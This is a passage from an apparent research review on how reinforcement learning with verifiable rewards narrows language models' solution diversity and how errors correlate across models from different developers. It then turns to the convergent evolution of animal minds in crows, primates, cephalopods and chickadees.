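| | Correct on a single attempt | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |

The share of solutions found rose before it fell. Zhou and Li measure a 67% decline starting from step 50, because the original model seldom wrote an answer in a valid format. The final model still found slightly more solutions than the original one. In a second model, which other developers trained with GRPO, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 43% between an early and a late version, while the share of solutions found fell from 47% to 27%.

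To test whether the models could still finish the neglected solutions, the researchers wrote the first number and operation for them. In families of solutions that the PPO model rarely used, this help raised its success rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. The version from step 50 reached only 11.3% with the same help. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing solutions that it had almost stopped attempting. The GRPO model showed the same pattern, with a smaller improvement.

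This supports the view that RLVR can leave alternative solutions partly intact. But the PPO model still failed almost four times in five after a correct start. With only three or four numbers to combine, the first operation also determines much of the solution. Zhou and Li found that on longer math problems, finishing a solution became a second obstacle.

Prompting the model to try another method did not bring back the missing solutions. But when the researchers blended the weights of some later layers with those of the same layers from step 50, the model found 37% more of the solutions and was no less accurate on a single attempt.

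### Is the objective or the optimizer responsible?

If A and B are both correct and only correctness is rewarded, a model receives the maximum reward whether it always gives A, always gives B or alternates between them. Many versions of RLVR also penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, as preference training does. The model that best balances reward against this penalty keeps the starting ratio between equally rewarded answers, so if A was twice as probable as B before training, it would remain so.

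On this basis, d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the concentration to the optimization process, while Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the objective of maximizing expected reward. Both describe the same mathematics, in which gradient steps reinforce each solution in proportion to how often the model already produces it. The objective neither prevents nor favors one solution taking over, so the optimizer is the more precise explanation. Dividing each logit change in the worked example by the output's probability would give A and B the same increase of 0.4 and keep their ratio at 2. Sinha and colleagues propose a correction of this kind, called inverse probability scaling.

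The objective can matter more when solutions differ in reliability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty can't always prevent one strategy from taking over, because a large enough difference in reward will outweigh it. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. If those rates are fixed and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.02, the formula from preference training multiplies the odds of the more reliable method by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148, so the model would use it more than 99% of the time.

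In that case the objective itself narrows the model's strategies, which may suit someone who wants a single answer. But the calculation assumes that training can't make the weaker method more reliable, and the Countdown results show that a model can get better at finishing solutions it rarely starts.

### Replaying earlier solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues try to preserve solutions that a model might otherwise stop producing. They store the first correct example of each solution the model finds during training and regularly train the model to reproduce these examples, while it continues to learn from its new attempts. Each stored solution gets equal weight, however often the model found it.

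They tested this on ModeBench with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model. Averaged over the five kinds of problem, the diversity of correct answers was 0.004 after ordinary training and 0.376 with replay. The probability that at least one of eight attempts was correct also rose, from 44% to 75%. Giving the ordinary method 50% more attempts to learn from produced no similar improvement, so the benefit doesn't come just from seeing more examples.

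Storing only one solution per problem still produced 58% of the gain in diversity. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from replaying any past success, and the rest from balancing several solutions. Replay added only about 2% to the time spent on learning.

The extra solutions were sometimes useful. The researchers took four correct answers from a model and then changed the problem so that some solutions no longer worked, for instance by removing a color. In graph coloring, at least one of the four answers still worked about 20 percentage points more often with replay. In MathIR, replay made almost no difference.

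Replay can preserve only solutions that the model finds at least once, and this version needs a program that can identify them. Li and colleagues developed a version for ordinary math problems. Before RLVR, they sample 128 solutions to each problem from the model and keep a varied selection of the correct ones. During training, they replay a solution only if it has become less probable than it was at the start.

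On six sets of math problems, Li and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-0.5B did about as well on a single attempt as one trained with GRPO alone (24.9% correct compared with 24.8%) and slightly better over eight attempts (46.9% compared with 45.4%). They also report that their method balanced accuracy and diversity better than other methods. However, they measured diversity by differences in wording, equations and meaning, and Lee and colleagues found that measures of this type are not a reliable way to detect differences in approach.

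A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model can also preserve variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that in three kinds of ModeBench problem, the penalty lowered accuracy more on average than replay did. It worked better in the Python and PantryPlan tasks, where the starting model already gave varied answers.

### GRPO and evolution strategies

Another way to test the optimizer's influence is to replace it. An optimizer called evolution strategies makes several copies of a model, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and has the copies attempt the problems. It then combines the changes according to how well each copy scored. For example, if increasing a weight by 0.1 raises the score and decreasing it by 0.1 lowers it, the optimizer increases that weight. It does this for all the weights at once, without backpropagation.

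Ba and colleagues trained four small models with GRPO and evolution strategies, using the same rewards and about the same amount of computation. They measured Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. The table gives averages over several sets of test problems, in percent:

| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, evolution strategies | Pass@32 before | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, evolution strategies |
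|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy on a single attempt for all four models, and evolution strategies gave a higher chance of success within 32 attempts (Pass@32). GRPO also reduced Pass@32 below its starting level in the first three models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also finds that evolution strategies are better suited to tasks that allow many attempts.

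The differences in Pass@32 are only 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Evolution strategies may also have preserved Pass@32 partly by teaching the models less, since the 7B model was slightly less accurate after training than before. The Llama model's results are better evidence of a real advantage, because its Pass@1 and Pass@32 both rose above their starting levels.

It's not clear why the optimizers differ. When the random changes are very small, evolution strategies follow, on average, the same slope of expected reward as the exact policy gradient in the example with A and B, so training should still tend to settle on one solution. With larger changes, the method favors weights that still score well when slightly altered, so its effective objective differs a little from GRPO's even though the rewards are the same. GRPO also scales rewards and limits updates in its own way. Ba and colleagues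 emphasize the variety among the altered copies, but their proof that this variety helps the final model depends on several conditions.

The comparison is weak evidence about strategies, because Pass@K measures how many problems a model can solve within K attempts. A model that solved every problem by the same method would still have a perfect Pass@K. On ModeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always solved a problem within eight attempts, but some much weaker Qwen models gave more varied correct answers.

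### Does RLVR add abilities?

Pass@K is also central to a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR outperform their original versions on a single attempt, but the original versions catch up when both get many attempts. They concluded that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what it could already do.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems in a single attempt. Its Pass@1 is 5%, but its Pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its chance to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two, Pass@1 rises to 72%, but Pass@256 falls to 80% because the model can no longer solve those two problems.

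*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites other work that supports this view, including evidence that models already backtrack and check their answers before RLVR. That evidence fits the doubts about whether RLVR created these behaviours in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in Pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success is probably around 1/8. Its Pass@256 on that problem would then be 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can barely raise that figure, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often and reduce its success on other problems. They call this overtraining.

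In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes through a set of math problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

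In a further experiment, they updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. Their reward penalizes wrong answers, so the model can learn from these failures by making similar attempts less likely. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above its original level. This is stronger evidence against a general limit on RLVR than the newly solved problems are, because it shows that the decline depends on which problems the model practices.

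Chen and colleagues may overstate how much of ordinary training is wasted, because one success in eight attempts can be luck. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its Pass@256 on that problem is only about 72%, so more training could still help. But about 4% of the time, the model would solve it at least once in eight attempts, and the calculation would then treat the problem as almost fully solved.

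The claim that RLVR adds abilities also depends on what counts as new. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 256 attempts about 77% of the time. If training raises that chance to 20%, Chen and colleagues would probably count the problem as newly solvable, while someone who agrees with Yue and colleagues could say that the original model could already solve it. More attempts with the original model could settle some of these cases, but they can never show that its chance of success was zero.

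## How alike are models from different developers?

Even if training leaves each model with only a few solutions, models from different developers could still complement one another if those solutions differ. Frontier models' solutions did differ to some extent on ModeBench, but on many other tasks the models give similar answers and make the same mistakes. It is less clear how much of this similarity comes from the models and how much from the questions.

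### Answers to open-ended questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. It tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reports detailed results for 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

Another network turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two answers was measured as the cosine of the angle between their lists. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

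Some answers matched almost word for word. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Because both models came from the same company, that match is weak evidence that models from different developers are alike.

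Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will score much higher for similarity than answers to unrelated requests. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range between models.

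Some similarity remains after this comparison. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to rule one out.

Counting ideas avoids having to interpret similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Two of these answers chosen at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time. This is substantial agreement between developers, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

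The river is also an ancient human metaphor, so the models may be reproducing a common human choice. Neither study includes human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues began to collect some but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people. On creative tasks, the models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were.

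### Shared wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, using results from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often both chose the same wrong option. This excludes the agreement that comes from both models being right. They compared the result with what they'd expect if each model chose at random among the wrong options:

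| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more with each other. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after accounting for company and, on Hugging Face, for architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency, which counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Their measure, CAPA, counts only the same answer as agreement. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on questions with n options, chance agreement is

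p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1),

and the score is again the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that is possible. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

In the earlier example of two models that were each 80% accurate, both were right on 75 of 100 questions and both were wrong on 15, which gave an error consistency of 0.69. If the questions have four options, CAPA is 0.71 when the models choose the same wrong option on all 15 of those questions and 0.28 when they never do.

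Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar errors.

### Tempting, hard and mislabelled questions

Both corrections for chance assume that all the wrong options are equally tempting. If every model that gets a question wrong chose one option 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time, two unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so attract the more accurate models.

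Mislabelled questions could also make strong models look more alike. A strong model answers most correctly labelled questions right, so mislabelled ones make up a larger share of its recorded errors. When two models both give the true answer to a mislabelled question, both are marked wrong and they appear to share a mistake.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make models' mistakes look much more alike than they are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models make independent errors. If each model finds the true answer 60% of the time, they give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each finds it 97% of the time, they give the same answer on about 94% of those questions, even though they share no misconceptions.

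Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why stronger models have more similar errors. Mislabelling could still help explain it, because a mislabelled question may be easy.

Studies of newer models have used more careful baselines. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Claude models on difficult science questions. Its baseline preserved each model's overall pattern of wrong answers to account for habits such as favoring a particular answer position. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed (67%), compared with an expected 31%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 10 of 14 (71%), compared with 38%. The difference was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7, which missed only 12 of the questions that GPT-4.1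 missed.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted. But the prediction assumes that each model's failures are spread independently across the questions, so hard questions that many models fail could still account for some of the excess.

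*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did adjust for difficulty when it tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. On a test called RewardBench, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. Like error consistency, error correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between frontier judges. However, the study measured difficulty by how well models with public weights performed. Those models were less accurate on RewardBench, so the adjustment might miss cases where strong judges correctly disagree with the label.

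*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because surprising events make everyone wrong in the same direction. If two forecasters independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they make identical errors even if they share no flaw.

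### Possible causes

Developers pretrain their models on overlapping collections of web text, so all of them can pick up the same common metaphor or misconception. This could explain the river metaphor even if the developers had no contact with each other.

Training on other models' outputs could produce closer matches. In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Overlapping web text is unlikely to produce such a close match, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so the reason remains uncertain.

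Similar preference data may also make models alike. If raters everywhere favor familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, preference training would push each developer's model toward the same typical answers. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar errors was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with later training contributing. This result doesn't show that preference data is the cause, because instruction tuning also includes imitating demonstrations.

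Kim and colleagues found that, with other measured features held constant, models on Hugging Face agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often if they shared an architecture and about 7 points more often if they came from the same company. But a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching from the usual transformer design to Mamba may not be enough to make errors more varied.

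Shared benchmarks could also make models more alike, since developers who work toward the same tests may improve the same skills and neglect the same others. Leaked test answers would reduce the number of apparent shared errors, because a model that had memorized the answer key would be marked right even where the key was wrong.

None of these studies separates the causes experimentally. The regression by Kim and colleagues comes closest, but a company's models share data, training methods and staff, so a same-company effect could come from any or all of these. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so reuse within a company can't explain their results, but training on a competitor's outputs could. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible explanations but did not test them. A direct test would change one factor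 at a time, for example by training copies of the same pretrained model on preference data from different groups of raters.

### Evidence that models differ

Tieman and Markou found that measurable differences between models predict how often the models fail together. They gave the 38 models 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*, and compressed the answers with a program similar to those that make zip files. If two answers contain the same patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. They then removed the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared.

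On ten separate benchmarks, pairs of models whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers. The average chance-corrected score for shared failures was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in meaning did not predict shared failures after accounting for ability. Similar answers to open-ended requests therefore do not reliably show whether two models will make the same mistakes. The compression measure might detect differences in writing style as well as in problem solving. The study also did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves results.

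The tendency of stronger models to make similar errors also has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on each of 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. However, this result comes from only one pair of strong models.

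Another sign of variety, though a weaker one than it seems, is that some models often succeed where others fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. When models in that study were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

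In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) shows that whether models all fail on the same question can depend on the question's format. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same 10.

### What shared errors do to votes and checks

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1³ = 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the models make identical errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one model alone.

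Real models fall between these extremes. The frontier judges' errors had a correlation of 0.42. Every pair of models would have that correlation if, for example, the models were all right or all wrong together on 42% of questions and erred independently on the rest. The majority would then be wrong in 0.42 × 10% + 0.58 × 2.8% = 5.8% of cases.

Accuracy and pairwise correlation don't fully determine how often a majority vote among three models is wrong. With both held fixed, the majority could be wrong as rarely as 4.8% of the time, if two models never failed without the third, or as often as 14.3%, if all three never failed together. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model in a group of three or more will fail at once. In that study, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 math problems, so no vote among them could have corrected those errors.

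When there are more than two options, it also matters whether the models choose the same wrong answer. With four options, if errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong ones, a wrong answer would win a majority only about 1% of the time, because two wrong models would usually disagree. Models that share misconceptions choose the same wrong answer more often, which makes a wrong majority more likely.

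On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote would probably have been much more accurate if the models' errors had been independent, since 15 independent models that are each right only 70% of the time would have a correct majority about 95% of the time.

Similar errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's answers, because a model with the same misconception will accept the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

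Using another developer's model may reduce correlated errors only slightly. In one of Chen's tests, error correlation averaged 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between families. In another, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

Because of that difference, combining answers from three different models of similar accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one. When Chen grouped three models without matching their accuracy, the majority answer was usually less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

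## How did natural selection produce different kinds of animal mind?

Models from different developers share data and methods, so similar answers from two of them may have a common source. Biologists face the same difficulty when two animals behave alike. A crow and a monkey can each hold about four colored squares in mind, although their lineages separated more than 300 million years ago and their forebrains look quite different. The same kind of thinking may have evolved twice, both animals may have inherited it, or two kinds of thinking may happen to produce the same score.

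### What selection can and can't explain

Natural selection changes a trait when individuals differ in it, their offspring inherit part of the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring they leave. An animal's fitness is its success in surviving and reproducing. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) counts a trait as an adaptation for a task only if it evolved through selection for that task and improves fitness as a result. Which traits improve fitness depends on the species' ecological niche, which includes its food, habitat, predators and companions.

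Selection usually modifies what an animal has inherited. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, compare cognition to vertebrate limbs, in which selection has reshaped the same set of bones for running, swimming and flying. They propose that selection similarly adjusts learning mechanisms that many animals share. In their model, a memory strengthens each time the animal encounters a cue, fades between encounters, and becomes permanent if its strength reaches a threshold.

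Suppose each encounter with a cue adds 1 unit to the memory of it, the memory loses 0.1 units a minute, and it becomes permanent at 4 units. If the cue appears every five minutes, the memory loses 0.5 units between encounters and becomes permanent at the seventh, after half an hour. If the cue appears once an hour, the memory fades completely each time. If selection slowed the loss to 0.01 units a minute, the memory of the hourly cue would become permanent at the ninth encounter, but the animal would also memorize more coincidences. The best rate of loss depends on how often useful events recur in the animal's niche.

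Real animals show this kind of tuning. Rats readily connect an illness with something they tasted hours earlier, but not with a light or a sound, which rarely cause illness in nature. Researchers changed which cues reliably predicted an outcome for fruit flies, and over 40 generations the flies evolved greater sensitivity to the more reliable cue.

Processes other than selection also shape minds. Related species can share an ability because a common ancestor had it. Constraints also limit what selection can change, since brain tissue uses a lot of energy and a gene that affects several traits can't easily alter just one. In *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, Leadbeater and Thornton (2025) describe a simulation of human ancestors by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles in which selection favored fertility, and brains grew larger because brain size was developmentally linked to fertility.

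Genetic drift is random change in how common the variants of a gene are in a population. If a variant makes no difference to fitness and accounts for 10% of the copies of a gene, it has a 10% chance of eventually replacing all the others. Two isolated populations can therefore diverge even if their niches are the same.

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, such as wings in birds and bats. A trait shared by two species is evidence of convergence only if their common ancestor lacked it.

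### Social life and finding food

Biologists have traditionally divided the pressures on cognition into two kinds. Social intelligence hypotheses emphasize the demands of living with others, such as keeping track of allies and rivals, while ecological intelligence hypotheses mostly emphasize those of finding food.

Brain scans provide some evidence for the social explanation. *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades* cites studies linking rhesus macaques' group size or rank to the volume of grey matter in brain areas involved in social behaviour. Another study found larger brains in olive baboons that lived in larger groups. But each study compared individuals within a single species, and living in a large group might change an animal's brain during its lifetime without any evolution.

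Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) write in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* that comparisons between species have produced conflicting results. Ring-tailed lemurs live in relatively large groups with dominance hierarchies, unlike many other lemurs. They respond more to social cues than their relatives do, but they are no better at controlling impulses or at spatial tasks. Social life may therefore improve particular social skills without raising general ability.

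Leadbeater and Thornton argue that the split between social and ecological intelligence is artificial, because real problems often combine the two. Elephants, for example, have to find water and food across vast areas, and they can learn from experienced members of their group.

Animals' traits and behavior can also change the selection pressures they face. Teja and colleagues, as summarized by Leadbeater and Thornton, found evidence in 50 primate species that changes in diet quality strengthened selection on genes that affect relative brain size. Better food can support a larger brain, which may then help the animal find better food. In social species, animals' decisions reshape the group and so change the problems its members face. A single pressure is unlikely to explain such histories, but each hypothesis can still predict which skills should differ between two particular species.

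### The case for convergence

Crows and apes are the standard example of convergent minds. Members of the crow family use tools, remember what they hid and where, and solve problems about as well as primates. Critics reply that many of these results come from specialists, such as tool-using New Caledonian crows and food-storing scrub jays, and may reflect narrow adaptations.

*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (Balakhonov and Rose, 2017) tested working memory, which holds information for a short time while an animal uses it. The task had no obvious connection to a crow's way of life. Two carrion crows saw two to five colored squares, which disappeared and then returned with one color changed, and the crow had to peck the changed square. The task closely followed an earlier experiment with monkeys.

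| Number of squares | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crow, correct | 94% | 82% | 74% | 56% |
| Second crow, correct | 95% | 82% | 78% | 57% |

Balakhonov and Rose estimate the crows' capacity at about four items, similar to the monkeys'. Both species also seem to have largely separate capacities for the left and right halves of their view. When the crows saw one, two or three squares on the side where the change occurred, their accuracy was 96%, 78% and 58%, respectively. Squares on the other side had little effect.

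The brains that produced these scores differ visibly. In mammals, most of the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, forms a cortex with layers of cells. In birds, most of it forms clusters without clearly visible layers. Birds also lack the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain. Yet the pallium has a similar relative size and internal connectivity in both groups, and neurons in both hold information in working memory by staying active during the delay.

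Balakhonov and Rose suggest that if crows and primates evolved this system independently, there may be no other neural solution for higher cognition. That would explain why such different forebrains work in similar ways. But two lineages are a small sample, and these two aren't fully independent, since birds and mammals both inherited a pallium from a common ancestor. The experiment also measured only behaviour, and the crows did better than the monkeys with few squares but worse with five, which could indicate a different mechanism.

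Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, provide a more independent test because they evolved large nervous systems, flexible behaviour and problem solving separately from vertebrates. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) reports that the octopus genome contains a greatly expanded family of protocadherin genes, which are important for the development of neurons. Biologists had previously seen such an expansion only in vertebrates.

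In other respects, cephalopods evolved differently from vertebrates. Squid speed up nerve signals with very thick fibres, while vertebrates insulate theirs with a fatty sheath. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish also edit the RNA copies of more than half of their active genes before making proteins from them, whereas people edit the copies of only a handful. Cephalopods are evidence that complex nervous systems can converge on some of the same materials and results, but also that more than one detailed design works.

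### The case for divergence

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that the way an animal senses and moves determines how it explores the world, and so what it can learn and how it knows it. In their view, thinking is not a separate stage between sensing and moving. They therefore object to the way researchers usually look for convergence, because most comparisons treat the senses as input and movement as output, and then try to isolate the thinking in between.

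Visual signals in the brain reach far beyond the areas anatomists label visual. Some of the areas they reach are also involved in attention, working memory and processing numbers, so it's hard to draw a clear boundary between seeing and thinking.

Behavioural experiments also suggest that an animal's body affects how its mind works. In a classic test, a baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, watches someone hide it in another, and often still reaches for the first place. Researchers usually take success to mean that the baby has a stable idea of the hidden object. But a baby who fails can pass if an experimenter attaches weights to its arms at the right moment or stands it up. In another study, how well three primate species predicted the outcome of sleight-of-hand tricks depended on how well each species can oppose its thumbs.

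These results show that bodies affect performance on tests of cognition, but they don't quite rule out a separate cognitive ability behind that performance. The weights might interrupt a baby's habit of reaching and let it use knowledge it already had. Barton and Barrett's stronger claim is more convincing for the octopus. Most of its neurons are in its arms, which taste what they touch, and an amputated arm continues to explore in complex ways. A test that treats the arms as simple tools of a central brain would miss much of how the animal gathers and uses information.

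Barton and Barrett also criticize the list of abilities that researchers test. Planning, self-control, memory of past events and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others) are all concepts from human psychology. Tests built on them can find only human-like abilities or their absence. Barton and Barrett note that researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether people are "wingless crows, limbed dolphins or bony octopuses".

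*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan, 2017) describes how researchers once treated fast learning as a mark of intelligence, but abandoned that criterion after they discovered how quickly honeybees learn.

Mikhalevich and colleagues make one of the best arguments for convergence. A flexible behaviour in one species may have several explanations, and an experiment often can't decide among them. But suppose that distantly related lineages, with different bodies and patterns of development, repeatedly evolve the same abilities in the same kinds of environment. If another species lives in such an environment and behaves in the same way, the pattern is evidence that it has those abilities too. On this view, differences between bodies strengthen the case, because an ability that evolves in very different bodies is unlikely to depend on one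 kind of body.

The argument works only if researchers have identified the mechanism in at least some of the lineages from evidence other than behaviour. Otherwise they would be inferring similar thinking from similar behaviour in every lineage, and using each doubtful case to support the next. Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour converges and that animals share some general problems, such as ordering actions correctly to obtain food, but they expect the mechanisms behind the behaviour to vary.

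### One rhythm from many circuits

Even within one type of biological circuit, the same activity can have different causes, a property called degeneracy. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, which drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections, and widely different settings produced almost the same rhythm.

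Differences between cells can cancel out. Suppose a cell's activity depends on excitation minus inhibition. A cell with excitation of 10 and inhibition of 7 has a net input of 3, and so does a cell with excitation of 5 and inhibition of 2. The two cells behave identically until conditions change. If a drug halves the inhibition in both, the first cell's net input rises to 6.5 and the second's to only 4.

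If two animals' circuits produce equally good rhythms, selection on the rhythm alone can't favor either circuit. Genetic drift can then change the circuits' settings, as long as the changes compensate for one another. These differences may still matter later, when a new temperature or diet affects some animals more than others.

The pyloric model undermines the assumption that similar activity requires similar underlying parts. It doesn't show that crows and monkeys remember squares by different methods, though, because it represents a small motor circuit. All its versions also had the same three types of cell, so they differed in settings more than in strategy.

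### Chickadees and the memory for hidden food

Mountain chickadees, small songbirds of western North America, hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and rely on them through the winter. The first researchers to study food storing expected species that store food to have better spatial memory than species that don't. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes the early results as equivocal, partly because species also differ in body shape and other traits that affect test scores. Comparing individuals of the same species avoids much of this problem.

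Chickadees can take such tests in the wild. *What's in a mate?* describes arrays of feeders that identify each bird by a radio tag. The birds learn where they can get food, then have to relearn when the location changes.

According to Sol and colleagues, Pravosudov and colleagues found that in one bird species, individuals with better spatial memory were more likely to survive the winter. Spatial memory is also highly heritable in this species. *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies* reports that spatial memory predicts how long the birds live, particularly at high elevations. When breeding conditions are good, females lay more eggs if their mate has better spatial memory, although it's unclear how they can tell.

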